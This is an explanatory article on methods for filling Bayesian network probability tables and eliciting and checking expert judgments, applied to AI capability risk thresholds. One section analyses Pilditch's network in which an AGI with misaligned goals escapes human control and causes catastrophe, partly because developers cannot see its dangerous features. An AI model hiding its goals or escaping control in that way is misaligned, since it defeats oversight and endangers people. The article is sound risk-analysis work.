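An AI model might be able to find unknown software flaws and also stay hidden in a network for weeks. If either ability alone gives an attacker a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two together give 40%, a noisy-OR using the two 1% figures gives about 2% for the pair. A company with a 5% limit would then release the model. Raising the inputs until the pair comes out at 40% doesn't solve the problem, because each ability alone would then have to be set at about 23%, and the company would restrict models that have only one of the abilities and carry a risk of only 1%.

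With two capabilities, the remedy is to ask the experts for all four rows of the table. In a larger network, the analyst can add a variable for "able to carry out the whole attack", which is true only if both abilities are present, and combine it with other routes to harm in a noisy-OR. Researchers have also extended the noisy-OR formula to allow causes to interact, and Anand and Downs test a 2004 version in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*. But these remedies help only if the experts notice the interaction first, so it is worth asking about at least a few combinations even when the noisy-OR looks adequate.

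The noisy-OR can also overestimate probabilities. If two hacking tools each succeed against 40% of companies, the formula gives an attacker who has both a 64% chance of success. But if both tools work only on the same badly defended companies, the true figure is still 40%. Adding a variable for the quality of the target's defenses would correct this.

### Ranked nodes and weighted sums

Many variables have degrees, such as low, medium and high, and no natural "absent" state. Fenton, Neil and Caballero published the ranked-nodes method for such variables in 2007. It places the states of each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, so that low covers the bottom third, medium the middle third and high the top third. A formula then combines the positions of the causes into a central value, μ, for the effect. Laitila and Virtanen call this formula the weight expression in *Advancing construction of conditional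 probability tables of Bayesian networks* (2022). Software draws a bell curve around μ, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area over each third as the probability of the corresponding state.

The simplest weight expression is an average, where xᵢ is the position of cause i and wᵢ is its weight:

μ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

If the effect needs all its causes, the analyst can use a weighted minimum instead. For each of the n causes, this takes an average in which that cause has weight wᵢ and all the others have weight 1, and then keeps the lowest result:

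μ = the smallest value of (wᵢxᵢ + the sum of the other x's) / (wᵢ + n − 1)

A weighted maximum keeps the highest result, which suits effects that need only one strong cause. The choice of function greatly affects the probabilities. Suppose an attack's danger depends on the attacker's skill, which is low, and the model's help, which is high. The table uses the midpoint of each third, equal weights (5 each for the minimum and maximum) and a standard deviation of 0.2.

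| Weight expression | μ | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.28 | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| Average | 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Maximum | 0.72 | 3% | 40% | 57% |

The minimum suits capabilities that are dangerous only together better than the noisy-OR does, but the method has a serious weakness for rare disasters. The 3% in the top row comes from the tail of the bell curve, so it depends heavily on the standard deviation, which experts have little intuition about. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the 3% to about 0.005%.

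The weighted sum algorithm takes another approach. Das's *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* (2004) proposed it for networks in which causes seldom act independently. Experts give probabilities only for "compatible" combinations, meaning those they find easy to imagine together, and a weight for each cause. For any other combination, the algorithm looks up the compatible situation that goes with each cause's state and averages them:

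P(effect | a, b) = w₁ × P(effect | situation typical of a) + w₂ × P(effect | situation typical of b)

In the hacking example, experts might think the two abilities typically appear together or not at all. With equal weights, the weighted sum would give a model with only one ability a probability of about 20% (half of 40% plus half of nearly zero), when the right answer was 1%. It therefore overestimates the risk from either ability alone, while the noisy-OR underestimated the risk from having both.

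Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, compared weighted sums with ranked nodes at a Brazilian software laboratory. The same experts helped fill two networks by both methods, one for choosing product features and one for choosing screen designs. Weighted sums produced the result the experts expected in 13 of 15 test scenarios, and ranked nodes did so in 8. Both methods ranked the options that the staff had chosen near the top, but the probabilities behind these similar rankings could differ greatly. For one rejected design, weighted sums gave a 77% chance of low value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% chance of high value.

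The designs' true value is unknown, so the study cannot establish which method was more accurate. The poor results of ranked nodes may also partly reflect how the specialists set the weights. The disagreement still matters for capability thresholds, because a company comparing a risk with a limit needs the probability itself, not just the ranking that a laboratory would need to choose between designs.

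### Interpolating from a few rows

With interpolation methods, experts fill in some rows of the table and a formula fills in the rows between them. Cain's calculator, designed for managing natural resources, needs estimates for the best case, the worst case and each case that differs from the best in one cause. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time with every capability present and never with none. Losing only the first capability lowers the figure to 20%, half of the full amount, and losing only the second lowers it to 10%, a quarter. The calculator multiplies these fractions, so losing both leaves 40% × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%. With five yes-or-no causes, experts fill in 7 of the 32 rows, but with three they still fill in 5 of the 8, which saves little work. The estimates for losing one capability at a time also show whether an attack depends on having all of them.

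InterBeta needs only the best and worst rows. It fits each with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Every other row gets a weight W between 0 (like the worst case) and 1 (like the best), and

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst)

with the same formula for β. In an example from Barons and colleagues, the best case has α = 0.6 and β = 1.2, the worst has α = 1.6 and β = 0.9, and a row with W = 0.85 therefore gets α = 0.75 and β = 1.155. The software then divides the curve into equal slices, one for each state. In the simplest version, W is the average position of the causes between their worst and best states.

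That average goes wrong when one cause dominates. Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta on a table about food security in Australia, which five experts had already filled in by hand. One expert expected 90% of households with a high income and good access to shops to be highly food-secure when little food was available. The same expert expected 28% if households had a low income but good access and plenty of food. InterBeta gave 51% in both cases because each had one of the three causes in its worst state. The fit improved greatly once each cause had its own weight. Experts can provide these weights in ordinary language, for example by saying that access to shops is 80% as important as the availability of food.

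*Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) reports a broader comparison, using tables that experts had filled in completely. These are the results for the largest table, which comes from a network about polar bears. Functional interpolation, the last method listed, requires experts' judgments on every combination of the causes' best and worst states.

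| Method | Numbers needed from experts | Rows with the same most likely state as the experts' table |
|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each cause | 11 | 76% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each row | 78 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 61–71% |

InterBeta with a weight for each cause seems to offer the best trade-off between effort and accuracy. It needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table, but it got the most likely state wrong in about a quarter of the rows. Blomaard and colleagues searched for the weights that best reproduced a table they already had, so experts who had to guess the weights would presumably do worse.

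For catastrophic risks, agreement on the most likely state is very weak evidence that an approximation is accurate. The most likely state in nearly every row is "no catastrophe", so an approximation could match the experts on that state in every row and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of catastrophe. A more useful test would be to ask experts directly about the few rows that contribute most to the total risk and compare their answers with the calculated values.

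Asking experts to review a drafted probability table is a weaker check. Hassall (2019) developed software that drafts a table from an expert's answers to a few simple questions, then lets the expert correct it. Barons and colleagues report that users made few corrections, some because they were daunted by the number of tables left and others because they had no strong opinion.

### Pilditch's network for misaligned AI

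Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, built a network for the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) with misaligned goals (ones its makers did not intend) causes an existential catastrophe. The network has 11 yes-or-no variables, and its percentages are for 2070.

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is affordable to build | none | 65% |
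| A workable design exists | none | 65% |
| Developers cannot see its dangerous features | none | 50% |
| Operators do not understand the system they put it in | none | 40% |
| That system offers the means for a catastrophe | none | 20% |
| The AGI has misaligned goals | design, operators' understanding | 80% or 60% with a design, otherwise 0 |
| It can escape human control | design, operators' understanding | 80% or 60% with a design, otherwise 0 |
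| It has enough power for a catastrophe | design, means | 100% with both, otherwise 0 |
| People have an incentive to build and deploy it | hidden features, goals, escape, power | from 1% to 80% |
| Someone builds it | affordability, design, incentive | 95% or 50% if affordable and designed, otherwise 0 |
| It causes a catastrophe | goals, escape, power, building, incentive | 95% or 10% if the first four hold, otherwise 0 |

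The last variable has five causes and so needs 32 probabilities, but 30 of them are zero because Pilditch treats misaligned goals, escape, power and the existence of the AGI as strictly necessary. Pilditch likens the first three to motive, opportunity and means in a murder case. The other two probabilities are judgments, set at 95% if people want to deploy the AGI and 10% if they don't. Similar logic determines 43 of the 68 conditional probabilities in the whole network. Most of the rest concern the incentive to deploy, whose probability falls to 1% if developers can see that the AGI is misaligned and able to escape.

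Pilditch took some figures from earlier analyses, including the 65% for affordability, and marked others as placeholders that experts had yet to study. To allow for disagreement, a program ran the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing the inputs at random each time from a range around the central values. The probability of catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. If someone has built AGI by 2070, the 2070 figure rises to 5.32%.

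Because the network is public, anyone can work out which assumptions matter. A single run with the central 2070 figures gives a risk of 1.6%, close to Pilditch's average. This result is proportional to the probability that the surrounding system offers the means for a catastrophe, so raising that probability from 20% to 40% would double the risk. Pilditch rightly recommends more research on that number. Whether developers can see dangerous features matters even more. The risk would be about 0.2% if they always could and about 2.9% if they never could.

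The network's structure also has a large effect on the estimate. Multiplying the overall probabilities of the conditions as though they were independent would give about 0.5%, a third of the network's estimate. A workable design makes misaligned goals, escape, power and construction all more likely, so they tend to occur together. Pilditch warns mainly that ignoring structure leads to overconfident predictions, but here it would underestimate the risk.

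Some of the independence claims are doubtful. The network has no arrow between misaligned goals and the ability to escape, so the two are independent once the design and the operators' understanding are known. But "a workable design exists" covers everything from a barely adequate system to one far more capable than its makers, and the more capable systems might well be more likely both to escape and to hide their goals. A capability variable with several states would handle this better than a yes-or-no one.

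The zeros should also be checked. Drużdżel tells students not to worry too much about the precision of their probabilities, which is sound advice for a figure like 60%. But Henrion points out that 0 can behave very differently from 0.01, since no amount of evidence can raise it. Zero is correct by definition for the probability that an AGI nobody has built causes a catastrophe, but not for the probability that an AGI gains enough power in a system that seemed to offer no means for it. Giving the second probability a leak of 5% would raise the final estimate by a fifth.

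The dates are the most outdated part of the network. It gives only a 5.6% chance that anyone builds AGI by 2043, which looks far too low after the progress of the past four years. The dates would be easy to update, but the incentive table is harder to fix because its 16 figures are one person's guesses about how people would react to a dangerous machine. That person, Pilditch, specializes in modeling inference and claims no expertise in AI.

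## Questioning experts and combining their answers

Pilditch's 16 guesses about incentives would be more credible if several people had answered the same questions independently. Researchers in ecology, public health and nuclear safety have long obtained probabilities from experts this way, and they have tested some of their methods by comparing experts' answers with the true ones. Conditional questions add further difficulties.

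### Where conditional questions go wrong

An expert asked for P(harm | capability) may estimate P(capability | harm) without noticing. In the three-variable network, that mistake would change the answer from 3% to 88%. It helps to ask for a count, as in "Of 100 models with this capability, how many would lead to a serious attack?", because this wording makes it clear that the expert should start from the models with the capability. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends counts wherever possible because people misread them less often.

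Experts may also imagine different versions of the condition. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour pilot with cybersecurity experts. They asked how likely a criminal group whose phishing emails had succeeded would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts were told that the chance without a model was 25%. They then had to assume that a particular hacking puzzle was "the hardest task that the LLM can solve". The five puzzles used had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

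The participants wanted to know how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Seven people answered all the questions, but two had misinterpreted them, so the researchers dropped their answers. On the fourth puzzle, the remaining experts in Group A ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, and those in Group B both ended at 33%. Group A thought that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of building malware. The average of the five answers is 48%, a figure that none of the experts gave. Discussion within the groups had also widened the average difference between them from 18 points to 25.

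The pilot can't establish how much a model helps criminals, because it involved only five people with a few minutes per puzzle, and the models of that time are now out of date. It is better evidence of how much a short question leaves unspecified.

Experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) combined three studies of health experts and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, an improvement on earlier research. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies covering 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of whether the truth fell inside and outside their ranges as often as it should.

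Changing how a question is asked can reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe earlier research in which asking separately for the lower and upper ends of a range made people slightly less overconfident. Haran had people divide 100% probability among intervals covering every possible value, so that they had to consider the extremes. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

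### A bad question and a better one

This question would fail the clarity test:

> How likely is a serious cyberattack if an AI model has advanced hacking skills?

One expert may picture a model that anyone can download, and another a model that only vetted security firms can use. A "serious" attack could mean a stolen customer list or a failed power grid. There is no end date, and attacks that would have happened anyway may or may not count. A better version is much longer:

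> On March 1, 2027, a developer starts selling access to a model to anyone with a credit card. The weights stay private. In tests, the model wrote working exploits for unknown flaws in 5 of 10 widely used, fully updated programs, without human help. It refuses open requests for attack code, and the developer closes accounts that it catches misusing the model. There are no other safeguards. No other model on sale does as well on these tests. Imagine 1,000 futures that begin this way. In how many does a criminal group without government backing cause over $1 billion in losses through a single cyberattack before March 1, 2028? Count ransoms, repairs and lost business.

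A companion question should isolate the effect of the release by keeping everything the same except that the developer withholds the model. Experts should see the two questions together, or they may change their other assumptions in between.

This much detail limits the answer to releases that resemble the one described, so analysts need to find out which details matter enough to include. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, strongly encourage a trial run with one or two specialists, who can point out ambiguities and estimate how long the questions will take.

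### IDEA: two private answers with a discussion in between

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions. Three of them, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model, combine many answers into one in quite different ways.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and answers it alone. A facilitator shows the group all the answers under code names and asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. The experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they do not have to agree. Each expert then gives a second answer in private, and an analyst averages the second answers.

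The standard question for quantities has four parts, always in the same order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. Since people choose different levels of confidence, the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level, often 80%:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

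upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L, U and B are the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level. Suppose an expert is asked how many of 100 criminal groups could get a working exploit from a model within a month, and answers 10, 40 and 20 with 60% confidence. The 80% range runs from about 7 to 47, and the expert can change it in the second round if it looks wrong.

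Asking people for their own level of confidence appears to reduce overconfidence, even if the analyst is going to rescale it. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence with the four-part question than with a three-part one. The estimated effect was a moderate 0.61 standard deviations, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 1.18. For the probability of a single event, such as a billion-dollar attack next year, IDEA omits the confidence question because people struggle to say how sure they are of a probability. They give only a lowest, a highest and a best figure.

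Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole procedure on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 measurements due in the following months, 13 of which they could later check. The groups' 80% ranges typically contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. Some of this improvement, equal to one question in 13, may have come from answering twice, since the study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion.

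Discussion seems most valuable for catching blunders. One group's average estimate of starfish density fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after three members revised their answers. The true figure was 0.14. A participant in the study admitted entering 60 and corrected it to 0.6.

The averaging step is IDEA's weak point. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their whole probability distributions, known as pooling, keeps both possibilities. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 46% larger than taking the middle of an equally weighted pool. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge similar evidence but keep the simple average because participants understand it easily and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the experts'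 distributions. Any kind of averaging can also make a panel's conditional probabilities inconsistent, even if each expert's own figures are consistent.

### SHELF: one distribution for the whole group

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group has to produce a single answer. The experts begin with a shared summary of the evidence. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below) and two quartiles, which split the ranges below and above the median into equally likely parts. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers, displays the curves together and asks the experts to explain the differences.

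The group then agrees on one distribution, though not every member has to believe it. They try to describe what a rational, impartial observer would think after listening to the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed numbers and explains what it implies, for instance a 5% chance that more than 60 groups in 100 succeed. If the experts find that implausible, they adjust the numbers.

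This suits a Bayesian network, because each row of a table gets one distribution and a record of the reasons for it. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and Hanea and Nane warn that dominant personalities can sway experts who meet as a group. A single panel can also hide disagreement. The two groups in the malware pilot might well have agreed on different curves, Group A on one centered near 58% and Group B on one near 33%, and a company that had convened only one group would not have seen the difference. Running two panels costs more, but it would show whether an apparent consensus depends on which experts took part.

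### Cooke's classical model: weights from test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. The experts answer the questions of interest as well as "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

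With M seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the actual shares of true answers in these four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst calculates

r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and leaves out any term whose share is zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Calibrated experts tend to score high, and overconfident ones score close to zero.

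An information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range, so more specific experts score higher. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In this example with ten seed questions, the information scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
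|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.498 | 51% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 48% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | under 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them six times in ten, when one in ten was expected, so performance weighting gives C almost no influence. Suppose experts A, B and C put the average chance that an attack succeeds at 10%, 20% and 60%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 30%, and performance weights give 15%. A company that tolerates a 20% chance would reach opposite decisions depending on which weights it used.

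The scores are less precise than they look. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same results as A and B, and consider both well calibrated. The two gave identical limits and differed only in four middle values, which one of them happened to get exactly right. That expert received the lower score because of how the method counts exact hits.

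The model is awkward to apply to AI because it was designed for continuous quantities. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. Analysts can instead ask about quantities, such as how many criminal groups out of 100 would succeed. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions in the same format as the real ones, preferably predictions from the same field. The unpublished results of a trial measuring how much an AI model helps novices would be a good source of seed questions.

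In two studies, experts who did well at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. If this is generally true, experts who will answer conditional questions need to be tested on conditional seed questions, such as "Of the software flaws with public exploit code last year, what share did criminals use within a month?"

### The dispute over performance weights

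Weights nearly always look good on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about one in five million.

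The measure of success was again calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights were slightly worse on calibration, with an average of 0.43 against 0.54, but gave considerably narrower distributions. Both averages are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated expert would achieve. Even so, this measure may reward narrow distributions more than someone setting a limit on catastrophes would want.

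Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same method, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke object that the method is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for predicting that same question. They also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

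The objection about bias is a good one, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the favorable comparisons. Cooke and colleagues have another argument, based on shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They conclude that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights. This does not follow, because even if experts differ in skill, ten or fifteen questions may be too few to measure the differences well enough to improve the average.

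The number of questions matters most when the analyst "optimizes" the weights by dropping experts whose calibration scores fall below whatever cutoff makes the combined result look best. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split of the seed questions, and seven of those eight received all the weight in some splits and none in others. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimized weights went almost entirely to one or two experts and gained little or nothing on new questions, while weights without this step had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights.

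A Bayesian way of combining experts also does well. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared it with equal weights and Cooke's model on 45 older studies. The probability that it was better on average was 99.9% against equal weights but only 66% against Cooke's model. Equal weights therefore seem to waste some information. Performance weights without optimization look like the safer choice when good seed questions exist, and equal weights are a reasonable fallback when they do not. An analyst can also use performance weights within IDEA, as Hemming, Hanea and colleagues do in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*.

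### Anchoring, fatigue, selection and conflicts of interest

People's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. For this reason, experts using IDEA give their limits before their best guess, and Hemming and colleagues advise holding back most background data until the first private answers are in. In the malware pilot, the experts saw the 25% baseline at the start, and six of the seven initial answers to the easiest puzzle were between 25% and 35%. That may be anchoring, or the puzzle may have been too easy to matter. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the puzzles would be a simple remedy.

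Fatigue limits how much of a network a panel can fill in. Hemming and colleagues suggest no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A 32-row table plus 15 seed questions would therefore take about three days. Organizers can spread the work over several weeks or divide the questions among panels. Mixing the seed questions with the real ones keeps fatigue from affecting only one kind.

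Reputation is a poor guide to who will answer well. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no useful relationship between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise. Participants recommended more men than women as experts (85 to 37), but the men's 80% ranges typically contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women's, partly because the women gave somewhat wider ranges. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide. Forecasting tournaments use it to identify "superforecasters", whom researchers have since asked about biological risk.

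Without such a record, it makes sense to recruit a varied group without worrying much about its size. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished the reef study. Organizers should invite more people than they need, since 18 of the reef study's original 76 participants dropped out, and the malware pilot invited 20 experts but ended with five usable sets of answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites this shortage of experts as a reason to try language models as estimators.

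Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because many of the people who know most about a model's abilities work for the company that wants to sell it. Hanea and Nane describe consent forms on which experts disclose such interests. Murray and colleagues put experts from the same organization in different groups, which at least stops them from reinforcing each other. Publishing every expert's answer and reasons lets outsiders see whether the company's employees gave lower estimates. Code names can be used if necessary, as long as they show who works for whom. Performance weights offer little protection, because an expert with a stake in the release can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then give a low estimate of catastrophic risk, which nobody will be able to check.

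## Checking that the probabilities are consistent with one another

An analyst usually has no true figure to compare with an estimate of catastrophic risk, but can still check whether an expert's estimates agree with one another. Suppose an expert is judging an AI model that nobody has tested yet. V is the ability to find unknown flaws in software, and L is the ability to move through a company's network from one computer to the next. The expert gives four probabilities:

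P(V) = 0.4

P(L|V) = 0.6

P(L|not V) = 0.1

P(L) = 0.5

These estimates are inconsistent, although each looks reasonable alone. By the law of total probability, the first three imply P(L) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, but the expert's estimate was 0.5.

### Coherence and sure loss

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained what is wrong with inconsistent probabilities by treating probabilities as prices. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example. A person who assigns 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to its only alternative will pay $1.10 for the two contracts, and exactly one of them will pay $1. The person loses 10 cents whatever happens, which is known as a sure loss.

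A set of probabilities is coherent if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. Nau (1981) proves in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* that this is true exactly when a single joint distribution could have produced all the probabilities. The proof covers conditional probabilities, which correspond to bets that are called off if the condition is false.

To exploit the expert, someone sells the expert a $100 contract on L for $50. The same person then buys three contracts from the expert: $100 on L given V for $60, $100 on L given not V for $10, and $50 on V for $20. The expert considers all four prices fair. These are the expert's gains and losses:

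| Outcome | L | L given V | L given not V | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and L | +$50 | −$40 | called off | −$30 | −$20 |
| V without L | −$50 | +$60 | called off | −$30 | −$20 |
| L without V | +$50 | called off | −$90 | +$20 | −$20 |
| Neither | −$50 | called off | +$10 | +$20 | −$20 |

Incoherence is a problem even though risk analysts don't bet with their experts. A company that wants to release the model can correctly derive 30% for L from the expert's figures, while a critic can correctly derive 50% from the same figures.

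### Three repairs and what they mean for a threshold

Changing any one of three figures makes the set coherent. The remaining one, P(L|V), would have to rise to 1.1, which is impossible.

| Change | P(V) | P(L) | V and L together | L without V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(L) to 0.30 | 40% | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| P(V) to 0.80 | 80% | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| P(L given not V) to 0.43 | 40% | 50% | 24% | 26% |

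Lowering P(L) makes sense if the expert had a famous attack in mind and overestimated how easily models learn to move through networks. A company that acts once P(L) reaches 40% could then release the model without new safeguards, which it could not do under either of the other repairs.

Raising P(V) makes sense if the expert thinks the model is stronger than the first answer suggested. This matters most if the danger comes from the two abilities together. If a company acts when the model is at least one-third likely to have both abilities, only this repair would require it to act.

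The last repair would be right if the expert had forgotten that attackers can move through a network with stolen passwords, without finding any flaws. Then a test for V would be weak evidence about L. Of 100 models like this one, 26 would have L but not V. A company that tested only for V would miss those 26, so it would need a separate threshold for L.

Arithmetic alone cannot determine how to fix an inconsistency, so the analyst has to show the expert the conflicting answers and ask which one was wrong and why.

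### Redundant questions

A completed Bayesian network is always coherent. In a network with an arrow from V to L, the expert fills in only P(V), P(L|V) and P(L|not V), and any three numbers between 0 and 1 define a joint distribution. The same is true of larger networks, as long as the probabilities in each row of each table add up to 1. If the expert's three numbers imply that P(L) is 0.30 but the expert believes it is 0.5, the software would report 0.30 and nobody would notice the inconsistency.

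Mistakes therefore come to light only if the analyst also asks questions whose answers the network already implies. To avoid anchoring, the analyst should ask them before showing the expert any calculated results. Four checks cover most cases:

| Check | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability | A direct estimate equals the weighted average over the possible cases | P(L) should be 0.30 |
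| Reverse conditional | P(V given L) = P(V and L) / P(L) | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 |
| Monotonicity | An event cannot be more likely than something it implies | P(V and L) cannot exceed P(V) |
| Range for a joint event | P(V and L) is at least P(V) + P(L) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of P(V) and P(L) | From P(V) = 0.4 and P(L) = 0.5 alone, between 0 and 0.4 |

Asking for the reverse conditional is a good way to catch experts who have confused P(harm | capability) with P(capability | harm). Monotonicity is a useful check for dates and amounts. An attack that causes at least $10 billion in damage cannot be more likely than one that causes at least $1 billion, and an attack by 2028 cannot be less likely than one by 2027. Probability theory does not require more capable models to be more dangerous, so an expert who gives a level 4 model a lower risk than a level 3 model is coherent,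 but should have to explain the answer.

The range in the last row is wide because the separate probabilities only loosely limit the chance of both abilities occurring together. If one ability has a 40% chance and the other has a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

Small conflicts are normal, so it is fairer to test an expert's ranges than their best guesses. Suppose the expert would accept values from 0.3 to 0.5 for P(V), 0.5 to 0.7 for P(L|V), and 0.05 to 0.2 for P(L|not V). P(L) could then be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.45. If the expert gives P(L) a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the two ranges overlap between 0.40 and 0.45, and the expert may simply have been imprecise.

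Redundant questions can also make an estimate more precise. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) imagine someone who puts the chance of an American energy crisis within ten years at 0.7. This person also puts it at 0.5 if better solar power arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, and considers the two cases equally likely. Those answers imply 0.65, and combining that with the direct estimate of 0.7 gives 0.67. The combined figure is three times as precise as the direct one if the errors in the answers are independent, but only 50% more precise if they are moderately correlated (0.5). The smaller gain seems more realistic, because one person's answers tend to draw on the same beliefs.

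### A test for larger sets

With dozens of estimates, conflicts can involve several at once, and checking pairs by hand will miss them. A linear program, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, can test the whole set. The unknowns are the probabilities of every possible combination of events. In the example these are a (V and L), b (V without L), c (L without V) and d (neither). None can be negative, and they have to satisfy one equation for each estimate, plus one that makes them add up to 1:

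a + b + c + d = 1

a + b = 0.4

a − 0.6(a + b) = 0

c − 0.1(c + d) = 0

a + c = 0.5

The first four lines give a = 0.24 and c = 0.06, so the last cannot hold, and the set is incoherent. When no solution exists, a companion problem called the dual produces bets that guarantee a loss, as Nau shows. Those bets help the analyst find the conflicting estimates, since any estimate with no bet on it is not part of that conflict. When a solution exists, the same program can find the lowest and highest coherent values for an event the expert has not judged.

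This method can miss some inconsistencies, which matters for rare capabilities. Suppose an expert gives P(harm|V) = 0.05 and P(no harm|V) = 0.80, which should add up to 1, but never states P(V). The program will find a solution by setting P(V) to zero, because then both bets are called off and the expert loses nothing. Requiring P(V) to be at least some small positive number fixes this. Nau also defines a stricter kind of coherence, which this expert fails because it rules out bets that the expert might lose and could never win.

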